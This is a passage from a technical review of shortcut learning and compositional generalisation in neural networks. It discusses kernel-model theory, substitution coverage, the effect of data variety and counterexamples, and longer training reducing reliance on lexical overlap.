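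In an ideal version of the Yelp grid, the two rules predict the training labels equally well. The denominator is then zero, so by the formula no amount of data makes the learner switch rules. But Fang and colleagues found that COOD accuracy rose with the number of texts.

One possible reason, which neither paper discusses, is that the models could not always tell a review's class. Suppose a review has a 70% chance of being negative, 25% of being neutral and 5% of being positive, counting the three classes as equally common. In the training distribution, label 0 then has a 60% probability given the review's text alone. But "It is great" never follows a negative review in training, so if the review ends with it, only the neutral and positive classes remain, and the probability of label 0 drops to about 17%. The template therefore helps with unclear reviews, and a model that ignores it does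 slightly worse on each one. This cannot explain the difference between the datasets, since the models misjudged even more in-distribution items on MNLI than on Yelp.

### What counts as simple for a network

Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, by which speakers gradually adopt forms that are easier to say, such as "plane" for "airplane". What is easy for a network to learn depends on its design and earlier training, just as what is easy for a speaker to say depends on their anatomy and the languages they already know.

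Researchers have not agreed on how to measure how easy a rule is to learn. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several candidates, including the number of parameters a model needs to learn the feature and how well a linear classifier can read the feature before training. Paren separates two properties of a feature. Predictivity is the share of examples on which the feature agrees with the label, and availability is how easily a network can learn to use it. A network may prefer a more available feature even if it is less predictive. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that image models sometimes relied on a feature linearly related to the label over a more predictive one with a nonlinear relation.

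Paren's own experiments used parity. The input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. This feature is hard to learn because no single bit predicts the label. With two hidden positions, parity is the "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The matching rule for positive and negative reviews is also an XOR, because the label is 1 when exactly one of the text and the template is positive.

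A small GPT-style Transformer handled noisy labels better than a plain feedforward network, but it learned parity over many bits poorly even with a lot of data, while the plain network improved steadily as the data grew. Paren attributes this to Transformers' stronger tendency to learn simple functions. The comparison is loose because the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and the two were trained with different learning rates and regularisation (measures against overfitting).

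*What they do when in doubt* (2020) used description length to compare two rules that a sequence model might follow, by adding up the bits needed to predict outputs block by block as the model learns. The faster the model picks up a rule, the fewer bits it needs for outputs that fit the rule. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied a related measure to the internal vectors of GPT-2, an early language model. In its sentiment tasks, the description length of the spurious feature ranged from 0.19 to 5.64 times that of the intended feature, so a spurious feature is not always the easier one to use.

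### Why a learner with fixed features adds up parts

In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) work out how ordinary training arrives at a shortcut in kernel models, something description length does not show. A kernel model turns each input *x* into a vector *φ*(*x*) by a fixed procedure and learns only the weights of a final linear layer. Very wide networks, and networks with large initial weights, behave approximately like kernel models because their internal features hardly change during training.

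The prediction of a kernel model is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

Here *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = *φ*(*x*)·*φ*(*x*ᵢ) is the similarity between the new input and the training example *x*ᵢ, and training determines the weights *a*ᵢ.

Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation compositionally structured if the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square, and less similar to a blue square. Such a representation separates inputs cleanly into parts but doesn't capture that some colours resemble each other. They prove that a model using such a representation responds to a test input by adding up one value for each part, and one for each combination of parts, that the input shares with some training example.

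For inputs with two parts, *z*₁ and *z*₂, the output on a training pair is

*f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂) + *f*₁₂(*z*₁, *z*₂)

and the output on an unseen pair is

*f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂)

The last term disappears because no training example contains both parts. Let *κ*₀, *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ be the similarities of inputs that share no parts, one part and both parts. Every training example shares at most one part with an unseen pair, so the prediction becomes

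*f*(*x*) = *κ*₀*A* + (*κ*₁ − *κ*₀)(*A*₁ + *A*₂)

*A* is the sum of all the weights, *A*₁ the sum for examples with the same first part, and *A*₂ the sum for examples with the same second part. *A*₁ depends only on the first part, and *A*₂ only on the second. The term *f*₁₂ lets the model fit any training labels, but it adds nothing to the output for a new pair.

The theorem separates tasks a kernel model can solve from those it can't. A kernel model can learn an ordering such as A > B > C by giving each item a rank and subtracting one rank from the other. But it can't extend an equivalence, where A = B and B = C imply A = C, because no sum of separate values for two items can show whether they belong to the same group. Lippl and Stachenfeld point out that judging equivalence between two groups has the same structure as XOR.

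### What an additive learner does on the Yelp grid

Lippl and Stachenfeld did not study the Yelp grid, but their theorem allows a calculation for it. Treat the text class as the first part and the template as the second. For a purely additive learner, without the term *f*₁₂, the four training cells require:

- *f*₁(positive) + *f*₂("great") = 0
- *f*₁(negative) + *f*₂("terrible") = 0
- *f*₁(neutral) + *f*₂("great") = 1
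- *f*₁(neutral) + *f*₂("terrible") = 1

The last two equations give *f*₂("great") = *f*₂("terrible"), and substituting this into the first two gives *f*₁(positive) = *f*₁(negative). The learner therefore treats the two templates alike and the positive and negative classes alike. It computes *f*₁(positive) + *f*₂("terrible") = 0 for a positive review with "It is terrible", and also 0 for a negative review with "It is great", but the correct label is 1 in both cases. The neutral reviews, which make the grid possible, also teach the learner to ignore the template.

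A kernel model has the term *f*₁₂ as well, so it could fit the training cells in other ways. Which way it chooses depends on how strongly *φ*(*x*) represents single parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld measure this with a number they call salience:

*S* = (*κ*₁ − *κ*₀) / (*κ*₂ − *κ*₀)

*S*(1;2) denotes the salience of one part out of two. At *S* = 0.5, the representation encodes only the separate parts. As *S* approaches 0, it encodes only the whole pair, and the model becomes a lookup table.

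The table below extends the calculation to kernel models, with −1 representing label 0 and +1 representing label 1. It assumes that the model fits the training cells exactly and that inputs with no shared part have zero similarity. The outputs are calculated from the model's equations, not measured in experiments.

| Cells | Correct output | *S* = 0.5 | *S* = 0.4 | *S* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
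| Both COOD cells | +1 | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.28 |
| Positive or negative + "okay" | +1 | −0.80 | −0.58 | −0.24 |
| Neutral + "okay" | −1 | +1.20 | +0.90 | +0.41 |

The model's output has the wrong sign in every test cell. On the COOD cells, the output is −*S*(1 + 3*S*) / (1 + *S* − *S*²), which is negative for every *S* above zero. A representation that encodes the pair more strongly makes the model less confident in the wrong answer but never corrects it. So the kernel model reproduces the text-only rule without any explicit preference for short descriptions.

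### Memorisation leak

A kernel model can also generalise badly on tasks that addition solves. Lippl and Stachenfeld show this with symbols that stand for hidden numbers from −4 to 4, where the model has to give the sum of two symbols. The training set contains every pair in which at least one symbol comes from a chosen set of *p* symbols. If the numbers average zero, both in the chosen set and overall, the output on an unseen pair is the true sum multiplied by

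*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*)

Suppose *S* = 0.4. If the training set contains only pairs that include the symbol for 0, then *p* = 1 and *m* is 0.67. For two symbols worth 3 and 4, the model gives about 4.7 instead of 7. With four symbols in the chosen set, *m* is 0.89 and the answer is about 6.2. The value of *m* is 1 for every *p* only when *S* = 0.5.

The error comes from how gradient descent, the usual training method, selects among weights that fit the data equally well. In a kernel model, it finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which tends to spread each answer across all the available features. Part of each training answer therefore comes from *f*₁₂, the term for the specific pair. This term is zero for a new pair, so that part of the answer is missing. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

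Choosing more symbols reduces the leak because each remaining symbol then appears in more pairs. The formula does not depend on whether the test sums lie inside or outside the range of the training sums. Deeper networks with random weights tend to encode whole combinations more strongly, and with the common ReLU activation the salience of single parts approaches zero as the number of layers grows. A very deep network of this type would memorise its training pairs and fail to generalise to new ones.

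In a classification task, a leak shrinks the output without changing its sign, so the answer stays right unless noise flips the sign. A shortcut shrinks the output further. Suppose a model must tell circles from squares and trains on a red circle, a blue circle and a red square. Guessing the shape from the colour (blue means circle, red means square) is right for two of the three. On the unseen blue square, the kernel model's output has the right sign but a size of only 2*S*² / (1 − 2*S*²), compared with 1 for the training items. At *S* = 0.4, the size is 0.47.

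### Shortcut bias in a task the model could solve

A stronger shortcut can also flip the sign. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's context task, each input has a context and two features, and each feature has six values split into two categories. In context 1, the correct answer is the category of the first feature, and in context 2, it is the category of the second. A kernel model can represent this rule because it can give a value to each pair of context and feature, and all of those pairs appear in training. The test uses pairs of the two features that were left out of training.

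In the hard version, the training set omits every input in which the first feature belongs to category 2 and the second to category 1. That removes 9 of the 36 feature pairs in each context. The first feature belongs to category 1 in 18 of the 27 pairs left in context 1, and the second belongs to category 2 in 18 of the 27 left in context 2. A rule that ignores both features and answers 1 in context 1 and 2 in context 2 is therefore right on two thirds of the training data, but it is wrong on every omitted input.

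An easier version omits only 4 of the 36 pairs, so the shortcut is right on 18 of the remaining 32, or 9/16. The easiest version omits one pair, so the shortcut is right on 18 of the remaining 35, hardly better than guessing.

Lippl and Stachenfeld calculated the behaviour of kernel models across the whole range of representations. On each version, a model got either all the test items right or none. In the hard version, a model succeeded only if its representation encoded pairs of parts strongly compared with single parts. In the easier versions, models with a much wider range of representations succeeded. The models that failed put large weights on the context and on the full combination of all three parts. They used the context for the two thirds of the data that it predicts and memorised the rest.

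This result bears most directly on why a capable learner goes wrong. The intended rule was available and fitted the training data perfectly, while the shortcut did not. The model still learned the shortcut and memorised the exceptions when that combination needed smaller weights. Small design choices, such as depth or activation function, can also determine which solution a network learns from the same training data. This may explain some of the conflicting results on whether separate representations of parts help.

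### Tests on image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld built versions of the addition and context tasks from pictures to test whether networks that learn their own features behave similarly. Each part was a random image from a category, such as a handwritten 7 or a photograph of a truck. They trained convolutional networks on the digits, and residual networks and vision Transformers on the photographs, with 20,000 to 40,000 examples. They randomly assigned categories to parts in each of ten repetitions so that similar-looking categories would not favour one answer.

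An additive formula closely predicted the networks' responses to new combinations, although the networks were free to compute something other than a sum. On the addition task, their outputs were too small by a roughly constant factor, as a memorisation leak implies. The factor moved closer to 1 with larger training sets, and also when the researchers placed the two digits further apart, which made a convolutional network represent them more separately. On the context task, all three designs scored above chance in the easier versions and below chance in the hard one.

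The theory is better at predicting the direction of an error than its size. The salience of single parts changed substantially while the convolutional networks trained, so these networks were not kernel models, and the formula gave the wrong size for the leak. With four chosen symbols, networks did worse on sums outside the training range, although the theory predicts no difference. The residual networks and vision Transformers also did not fit their training data perfectly.

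### Where networks go beyond addition

The theory's main restriction is that it assumes fixed features. When Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small networks on the equivalence task, those with large initial weights kept their features nearly fixed and failed on new pairs, as the theorem requires. Networks with very small initial weights changed their features and generalised correctly. Their hidden units had developed identical weights for equivalent items, so a unit that responded to the training pairs (A, B) and (B, C) also responded to (A, C). A convolutional network trained on pictures of digits also generalised to some extent, but only if the digits were far enough apart.

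A network that learns the features can still fail on new combinations of them. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), an ordinary fully connected network learned an XOR-like task perfectly but got every recombined item wrong in all 25 runs. A network that met three extra conditions on its structure and training got every recombined item right, but dropping any one condition reduced the score to zero.

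Lippl and Stachenfeld left language models to future work, and Cheng and Lippl (2026) have since tested an extension of the theory on pretrained language models in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*. In their task, most items follow an order, such as A > B > C, but one training pair contradicts it and creates a loop, as in C > D > E > C. The model has to remember this exception and still judge that B comes before F, a pair it has not seen.

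The theory predicts that a purely additive learner can rank the items but cannot store the exception, while a learner that encodes only whole pairs can store the exception but cannot rank the items. Whether learners in between can do both depends on the representation and on how strongly training penalises large weights. After fine-tuning on ordered relations, the language models generalised according to the order but also made the kinds of systematic mistake the theory predicts. These results support the theory for language models on a task that addition mostly solves, but they do not show how the models behave on tasks with the structure of XOR.

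The grid of texts and templates is such a task. COOD accuracy was below chance on MNLI, as the additive calculation predicts, but well above chance on Yelp. An additive learner cannot score above chance here, so fine-tuning on Yelp must have produced something other than a sum of separate values for text and template.

Fine-tuning may have changed the features, as happened in the small networks that learned equivalence. Alternatively, the theory's assumption that the classes are equally similar may not hold for reviews. Sentiment runs along a scale, so a negative review is more like a neutral one than like a positive one. A model that had learned to answer 1 for neutral reviews with "It is great" might extend that answer to negative reviews without changing its features. Entailment, neutral and contradiction have no such obvious order. Fang and colleagues' scores fit either explanation. Telling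 them apart would require measuring how similar the models' internal vectors for the three classes were before and after fine-tuning.

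## Whether models need more data or more varied data

Fang and colleagues found that COOD accuracy rose with the number of texts, even though every added text used one of the same four combinations. A training set can grow by adding new content in familiar combinations, as theirs did, or by adding new combinations. The three views lead to different predictions for these two kinds of growth.

If pretraining and enough data teach models to recombine familiar parts, adding either more data or more varied data should raise accuracy on new combinations, even if the bias remains. If models only appear to recombine parts because of prior exposure or repeated patterns, new examples should help only with test items that they connect to something in the training data. If biased data make the shortcut easier to learn, more examples that fit the shortcut should have little effect, and only new combinations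 that contradict it should raise accuracy.

### When two fragments can replace each other

Testing the exposure view requires a measure of how strongly the training data support the answer to a particular test item. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, provide one. Their main task turns three symbols into one output in two steps:

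*t* = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃)

The first function turns the first two symbols into an intermediate result, *b*, which never appears in the data. The second combines *b* with the third symbol. Pairs of symbols that produce the same *b* are interchangeable, but a learner has to infer this from inputs and outputs alone.

Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally *k*-equivalent if they share at least *k* contexts in the training data and give the same output in every context they share. They draw a substitution graph, with a point for every possible input and a line between any two inputs that differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. The *k*-coverage of a training set is the set of all inputs that can be reached from a training input by following these lines.

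The example below has seven training items. The letters *u*, *v*, *w* and *z* are outputs, a dash means the item is missing from training, and a question mark means it is a test item.

| First two symbols | Third symbol 1 | Third symbol 2 | Third symbol 3 | Third symbol 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQ | *u* | *v* | ? | ? |
| RS | *u* | *v* | *w* | – |
| TU | – | – | *w* | *z* |

PQ and RS share two contexts and agree in both, so they are equivalent at *k* = 2. Replacing RS with PQ in the third column gives the answer *w* for PQ3. PQ and TU never share a context, so linking them requires RS. RS and TU share only one context, so they are equivalent only at *k* = 1. At that level, PQ4 connects to RS4 and RS4 to TU4, which gives the answer *z* for PQ4. An item's *k*-cutoff is the highest *k* at which it is still within coverage, which is 2 for PQ3 and 1 for PQ4.

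Chang and colleagues trained networks of the GPT-2 design from scratch, using 50 symbols and randomly generated functions. Random functions have no regularities such as *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*, so substitution was the main way to reach an unseen answer. They made 70% of each function's inputs available for training, which allowed about 61,000 complete items, and sampled the training set from these items. The main test used new items whose two steps had both occurred in training. Accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%, on control items with a step missing from training.

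With 5,000 training examples, every item in the main test lay within coverage at *k* = 1, so a learner that relied on a single shared context would have answered them all. The networks needed much stronger evidence. Even with 10,000 examples and up to 50,000 passes through them, items with low cutoffs improved late and much more slowly than items with high cutoffs. When the researchers stopped training 100 passes after a network had fitted its examples, accuracy jumped from failure to complete success at around 20,000 examples.

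Coincidence may explain why one shared context is not enough, though Chang and colleagues do not give this calculation. With 50 possible intermediate results, two random pairs have the same *b* about 2% of the time, and two pairs with different *b* give the same output in a given context about as often. If two pairs agree in the one context they share, the chance that they are interchangeable is therefore only about 50%. It rises to about 98% if they agree in two contexts.

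The networks' internal vectors supported this account. Pairs with the same *b* formed clusters, and the clusters were tighter for items with higher cutoffs. Swapping in a vector from another input changed the answer accordingly. Chang and colleagues call all such generalisation pattern matching, but a network that groups pairs by their intermediate result and passes that result to a second step has also learned the parts of the task. So the exposure view and the recombination view can describe the same success within coverage. They differ over whether a model can go beyond coverage, and these tasks removed most ways of doing so.

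### How the required data grow with the number of symbols

Chang and colleagues also prove how many examples a learner of this kind needs. For a two-step task with *n* symbols and randomly sampled training data, a learner that requires *k* shared contexts can answer all the test items, with high probability, once the number of examples *N* reaches about

*N* ≈ *n*^(2.5 − 0.5/*k*)

apart from logarithmic factors. For *k* of 2 or more, they also construct tasks on which fewer examples are not enough.

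A rough count shows where the exponent comes from. There are *n*² pairs and about *n* intermediate results, so about *n* pairs lead to each result. If *N* examples are spread over *n*³ possible inputs, the probability that a given pair occurs with a given third symbol is *p* ≈ *N*/*n*³. The chance that two pairs share *k* contexts is then on the order of (*np*²)^*k*. Linking all the pairs that lead to the same result requires at least about one partner for each pair, so *n*(*np*²)^*k* must be about 1. Solving for *N* gives the formula.

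The required data grows as a power of the number of symbols, with an exponent of 2 for *k* = 1, 2.25 for *k* = 2, and close to 2.5 for large *k*. At *k* = 2, doubling the number of symbols multiplies the required data by about 4.8 and the number of possible inputs by 8. So as symbols are added, the number of combinations the learner needs grows quickly, even though it is a smaller share of all possible combinations. Redhardt and colleagues found a similar pattern in their modular tasks, where the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

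The researchers measured the exponent for networks of three sizes, using between 50 and 200 symbols.

| Weights | Two steps | Two parallel steps, then a third | Three steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| 96 million | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |

For the two-step task, the exponent hardly changed as the networks grew about twentyfold. A Mamba network, which has a different design, also gave a value in the predicted range. This is evidence that a larger network cannot make up for missing combinations. The results do not test the theorem precisely, because any exponent from 2 to 2.5 fits some value of *k*. The exponent for parallel steps was less clearly stable, falling from 2.47 to 2.17. Even where the exponent is stable, large and small networks may need different numbers of examples, because the exponent measures only how fast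 the requirement grows.

### When one symbol affects the answer in two ways

More combinations help less if they don't show which fragments are interchangeable. In another of Chang and colleagues' tasks, the second symbol, *x*₂, feeds into the first function and also directly into the second. Two pairs with the same intermediate result can therefore give different outputs, and they are interchangeable only if they also have the same *x*₂. The researchers call this path ambiguity.

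GPT-2 networks failed to master this task within the usual training limit, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 available examples. Enlarging the network to 1.5 billion weights did not noticeably help. After 36,000 passes through the data, a network reached 96% accuracy, but its internal vectors still didn't group pairs by their intermediate result alone. It had learned a separate version of each result for each value of *x*₂. The network therefore reached high accuracy by covering almost all the combinations, without forming a single representation of each result that it could reuse.

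### Substitution on the Yelp grid

The same definitions give a wrong answer on the grid of Fang and colleagues. The templates "It is great" and "It is terrible" both appear with every neutral training text, and the label is 1 each time. They share no other texts. The two templates are therefore equivalent by Chang and colleagues' definition, with *K* shared contexts as evidence.

A learner that relies on substitution would treat a positive review with "It is terrible" like a positive review with "It is great" and answer 0, when the correct answer is 1. Each additional neutral text makes the two sentences look more interchangeable, so a larger *K* should make the learner more confident in its mistake.

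COOD accuracy rose with *K* instead, which counts against both a pure substitution learner and the simplest version of the shortcut view. The reviews whose class is unclear may explain part of the rise, since the template carries some information about their labels. Whatever the cause, the models were using something that neither the number of shared contexts nor the fit of the text-only rule captures.

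### More examples of words and more kinds of structure

Kim and Linzen increased the number of training examples for each controlled word in COGS from 1 to 100. Average accuracy on the generalisation test rose from 35% to 63% for Transformers and from 32% to 54% for the better type of recurrent network. The gains for Transformers varied widely between cases.

| What the test requires | 1 example per word (%) | 100 examples per word (%) |
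|---|---|---|
| Using a noun as an object after seeing it only as a subject | 31 | 86 |
| Using a noun as a subject after seeing it only on its own | 17 | 83 |
| Using a verb after "to" after seeing it only on its own | 0 | 89 |
| Using a name as an object after seeing it only on its own | 0 | 23 |
| Modifying a subject with a phrase such as "on the table" | 0 | 0 |
| Nesting clauses more deeply than in training | 0 | 0 |
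| Nesting phrases more deeply than in training | 0 | 0 |

Only cases involving single words improved. Enlarging the network did not help as much as adding examples. A Transformer with nearly five times as many weights averaged 20%, and its results varied greatly between runs.

The zeros in the last three rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experiment added examples of particular nouns, names and verbs but no new kinds of structure. It shows that more experience with words does not carry over to structures, but not whether more varied structures would help.

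Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) tested this possibility in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. They argue that COGS makes structures look harder because it contains many different words but few kinds of structure. They measure variety by counting the grammatical rules that can build a given type of phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" come from one rule, while "a cat on a mat" comes from another. Replacing "cat" with "dog" creates a new sentence but doesn't increase variety by this measure.

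The researchers added adjectives, plurals and verb tenses to COGS and to a related dataset, and made more than a hundred versions of SCAN with different amounts of variety. Accuracy on new combinations correlated with variety as strongly for structures as for words. This agrees with Patel and colleagues' finding that networks trained on SCAN learned to use "jump" when the training set contained more action words but not more commands.

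Some researchers object that the structural tests are unfair because the training data do not determine the answer. By a definition that Moisio and colleagues attribute to Geiger and colleagues (2019), training data are fair if they show every step with each of its possible inputs. COGS does not meet this standard because its training data never show a subject modified by "on the table". Moisio and colleagues consider the standard too strict. Their results support this view to the extent that variety elsewhere in the grammar helped, because those examples could not have supplied the missing combination.

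### Changing amount and variety separately

In COGS, giving a model 100 examples of a word increases both the amount and the variety of its data, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. In Chang and colleagues' tasks, a larger sample mostly means more distinct combinations. Other experiments have held one factor fixed while changing the other.

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, did this with small language models. Each of 100 "facts" was a pair of tokens, such as a name and the token that should follow from it. They inserted the pairs into sequences from ten templates, which differed in the surrounding tokens, the positions of the pair, or both. During training, a fact appeared in 10% to 90% of the templates. They then tested each fact in templates where the model had never seen it.

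All the models eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar templates. In unfamiliar ones, the result depended on how the templates differed. With some types of template, models trained at the lowest variety never learned to recall the facts, however long they trained. High variety slowed learning at first but gave better results later, so medium variety worked best when training was short.

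Behnia and colleagues also transferred parts of a model trained on varied data into a new model. The new model recalled facts better in unfamiliar templates when it received both the input and output token vectors, even though its own training data had little variety. Replacing only one set did not repair factual recall. This suggests one way pretraining could reduce the need for varied fine-tuning data, although these models had only four layers and an artificial vocabulary.

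The most direct comparison of data quantity and variety comes from image recognition. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to identify two attributes of an image, such as an object's colour and shape. They controlled which pairs of values appeared and how many images showed each pair.

To test whether more data helps, the researchers used two attributes with three values each, and paired each value with only one value of the other attribute in training. They increased the number of training images fourfold, up to 120,000 on two of the datasets. Accuracy on unseen pairs remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones.

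This was a severe test because each colour predicted the shape perfectly, even in the added images. The result is strong evidence that more data alone does not remove a shortcut that always works, but weaker evidence about data in which the shortcut sometimes fails.

Accuracy rose when Uselis and colleagues increased the variety of the training data. Networks trained on less than about 10% of the possible pairs were near chance on the remaining pairs. Those trained on 25% to 75% of the pairs reached 60% to 80% accuracy, and those trained on more than that exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. More values per attribute also improved accuracy when dataset size stayed fixed. The researchers selected the best version of each network using the test items, so these figures are favourable to the networks.

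The networks' internal vectors changed along with accuracy. When the training data was highly varied, the vector for a red heart was close to the sum of a vector for red and a vector for heart. The researchers prove that if such sums are exact and the attribute vectors are sufficiently independent, two pairs per value are enough to identify all the other pairs. With *n* values for each attribute, the sums have 2*n* − 1 independent directions, and two pairs per value give 2*n* observations. The networks needed many more pairs because they first had to learn vectors that add up in this way.

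Pretrained image models did better than networks trained from scratch but still improved with more varied pairs. The best models identified some attributes with over 90% accuracy from two pairs per value, but none did so for every attribute. Large image collections can still lack variety. In LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, combinations such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or absent.

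*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found the same pattern in image generators. With the total number of training images fixed, accuracy on unseen combinations rose with the number of combinations covered, but not with the number of samples of each one. Both findings come from vision models, and language could differ because sentences provide more indirect evidence about which words behave alike.

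### What an agent's training cases leave out

In a closer example from language models, Abouzahra (*Learning When to Withdraw*, October 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 3 billion weights, to manage purchases in a simulation. Each planned action depends on conditions such as a supplier's certificate or permission to spend money. If a condition fails, the model should withdraw the actions that depend on it and keep the others.

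One copy of the model trained on the original set of 3,000 scenarios. Three other copies, each with a different system prompt, trained on an enriched version. The enriched set added both actions with a backup source of support and permissions that derived from other permissions. It had slightly fewer training examples than the original (12,302 versus 12,748), so any benefit did not come from more data.

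Neither set contained forbidden combinations, where two actions are allowed separately but not together and the model has to reduce the scope of the later one. The table gives results on scenario types that Abouzahra kept out of training.

| Case | Present in which training set | Original | Enriched, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup support remains: action wrongly withdrawn | Enriched | 26 of 34 | 0–1 of 34 |
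| Permission depends on a revoked one: action correctly withdrawn | Enriched | 13 of 55 | 26–41 of 55 |
| Permission is independent of the revoked one: action correctly kept | Enriched | 12 of 18 | 6–9 of 18 |
| Forbidden combination: later action correctly reduced | Neither | 0 of 19 | 0–3 of 19 |
| Illegitimate message: correctly reported | Both | 0 of 67 | 0 of 67 |

The first row is consistent with a shortcut in which the model withdraws every action that mentions the failed condition. No action in the original set had backup support, so no example showed that this shortcut could fail. The system prompt stated the correct rule and gave a worked example, but the model trained on the original set still made the mistake in most cases. Two earlier models trained on similar data wrongly withdrew 15 and 16 of 34 actions that had backup support.

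Fine-tuning may also have weakened a skill that the training set left out. On a second set of new scenarios, the original Qwen model handled 15 of 21 forbidden combinations correctly, while the fine-tuned copies handled between 0 and 6. The comparison is imperfect because the models ran at different numerical precisions. The decline was not visible in overall agreement with the correct decisions, which rose from 54% before fine-tuning to between 77% and 83% after it.

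The other rows show that including a case in training is not always enough. Enrichment added dependent and independent permissions with equal probability, yet the models became more likely to withdraw actions of both kinds, as if they had learned to respond to any revoked permission regardless of its type. None of the models reported illegitimate messages, although about a quarter of the original and enriched training examples required a report. Abouzahra could not determine whether this failure came from learning or from a technical fault.

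Each version had only one training run, and the enriched set changed several things at once. The drop from 26 errors to at most one is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but the study can't prove that the backup cases alone caused it. Abouzahra proposes comparing training sets of equal size that differ only in the counterexamples for one rule.

### What "sufficient data" has to include

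Fang and colleagues say that models can recombine parts "with sufficient data", by which they mean a large enough number of texts. Their training sets never contained a counterexample to the text-only rule. The other experiments suggest that the number of texts, their variety and the presence of counterexamples have different effects, and the formula that Marty and colleagues use for simplicity bias shows how these factors interact.

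Suppose the intended rule takes 800 more bits to describe than the shortcut and predicts every label, while the shortcut fails on a share *q* of the training examples. In the ideal case, the shortcut then costs *H*(*q*) extra bits per example, where

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

The learner should switch to the intended rule after about 800 / *H*(*q*) examples.

| Share of counterexamples | Examples needed for the switch | Counterexamples among them |
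|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,700 | 170 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 70,000 | 70 |
| None | No number is enough | 0 |

On this account, a large dataset can compensate for counterexamples being rare, but not for their being absent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a training set of restaurant reviews with all the counterexamples removed, so the positive reviews mention the ambiance and the negative ones do not. The model learns to predict a positive review whenever "ambiance" appears.

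Variety matters because a learner can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions instead of learning the intended rule. The total *N* · *H*(*q*) is roughly the number of bits needed to list which examples are exceptions, so the intended rule is a shorter description than the shortcut plus this list only when the list is long. A hundred different counterexamples, especially ones involving different parts and contexts, lengthen the list much more than one counterexample repeated a hundred times.

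The ideal learner does not fully describe real models, because it does not explain why COOD accuracy rises with *K* or why Abouzahra's models still confused the two kinds of permission after seeing both. In the main experiment, COOD accuracy on MNLI stayed below 50%, so Fang and colleagues did not show that their data were sufficient for that task in any of the three senses.

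## Whether longer training strengthens or weakens shortcuts

Even with the same training data, a model may follow different rules early and late in training. In the Yelp experiment by Fang and colleagues, training for too many epochs seemed to strengthen the shortcut, since it hurt COOD accuracy most. Several other studies found that models rely less on shortcuts as training goes on, often while in-distribution accuracy changes little.

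These findings could be reconciled if long training helps when the data contain counterexamples to the shortcut and hurts when they contain none, as in the Yelp grid. Counterexamples keep producing errors for training to correct until the model handles them correctly. Without counterexamples, following the shortcut produces no such errors.

### Word overlap after one epoch and after six

Two sentences that share most of their words often mean much the same, so a model can do well by counting shared words. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) measured how much fine-tuned models rely on this shortcut, called lexical overlap, in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*. They trained models on three standard datasets and tested each model on a contrastive set, in which nearly all the words overlap but the shortcut is right for only some items.

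- For inference, they trained on MNLI and tested on part of a set called HANS. The shortcut is right that "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor", but it fails on pairs with subject and object exchanged, like the doctor and lawyer pair from McCoy and colleagues.
- For paraphrase detection, they trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora and tested on a set called PAWS. One of its pairs is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"
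- For reading comprehension, they trained on SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the passage. They built their own test set, ALSQA, by having people reword 365 questions to share more words with the passage.

Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned each model six times and reported the median. They measured reliance on the shortcut as accuracy on examples where it gives the right answer minus accuracy on examples where it gives the wrong one. The table gives the inference results in percent, with the difference in percentage points.

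| Model | Epochs | MNLI | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
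| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 |

The difference shrank for every model, while MNLI accuracy rose by less than two points. Larger models relied less on the shortcut at both stages.

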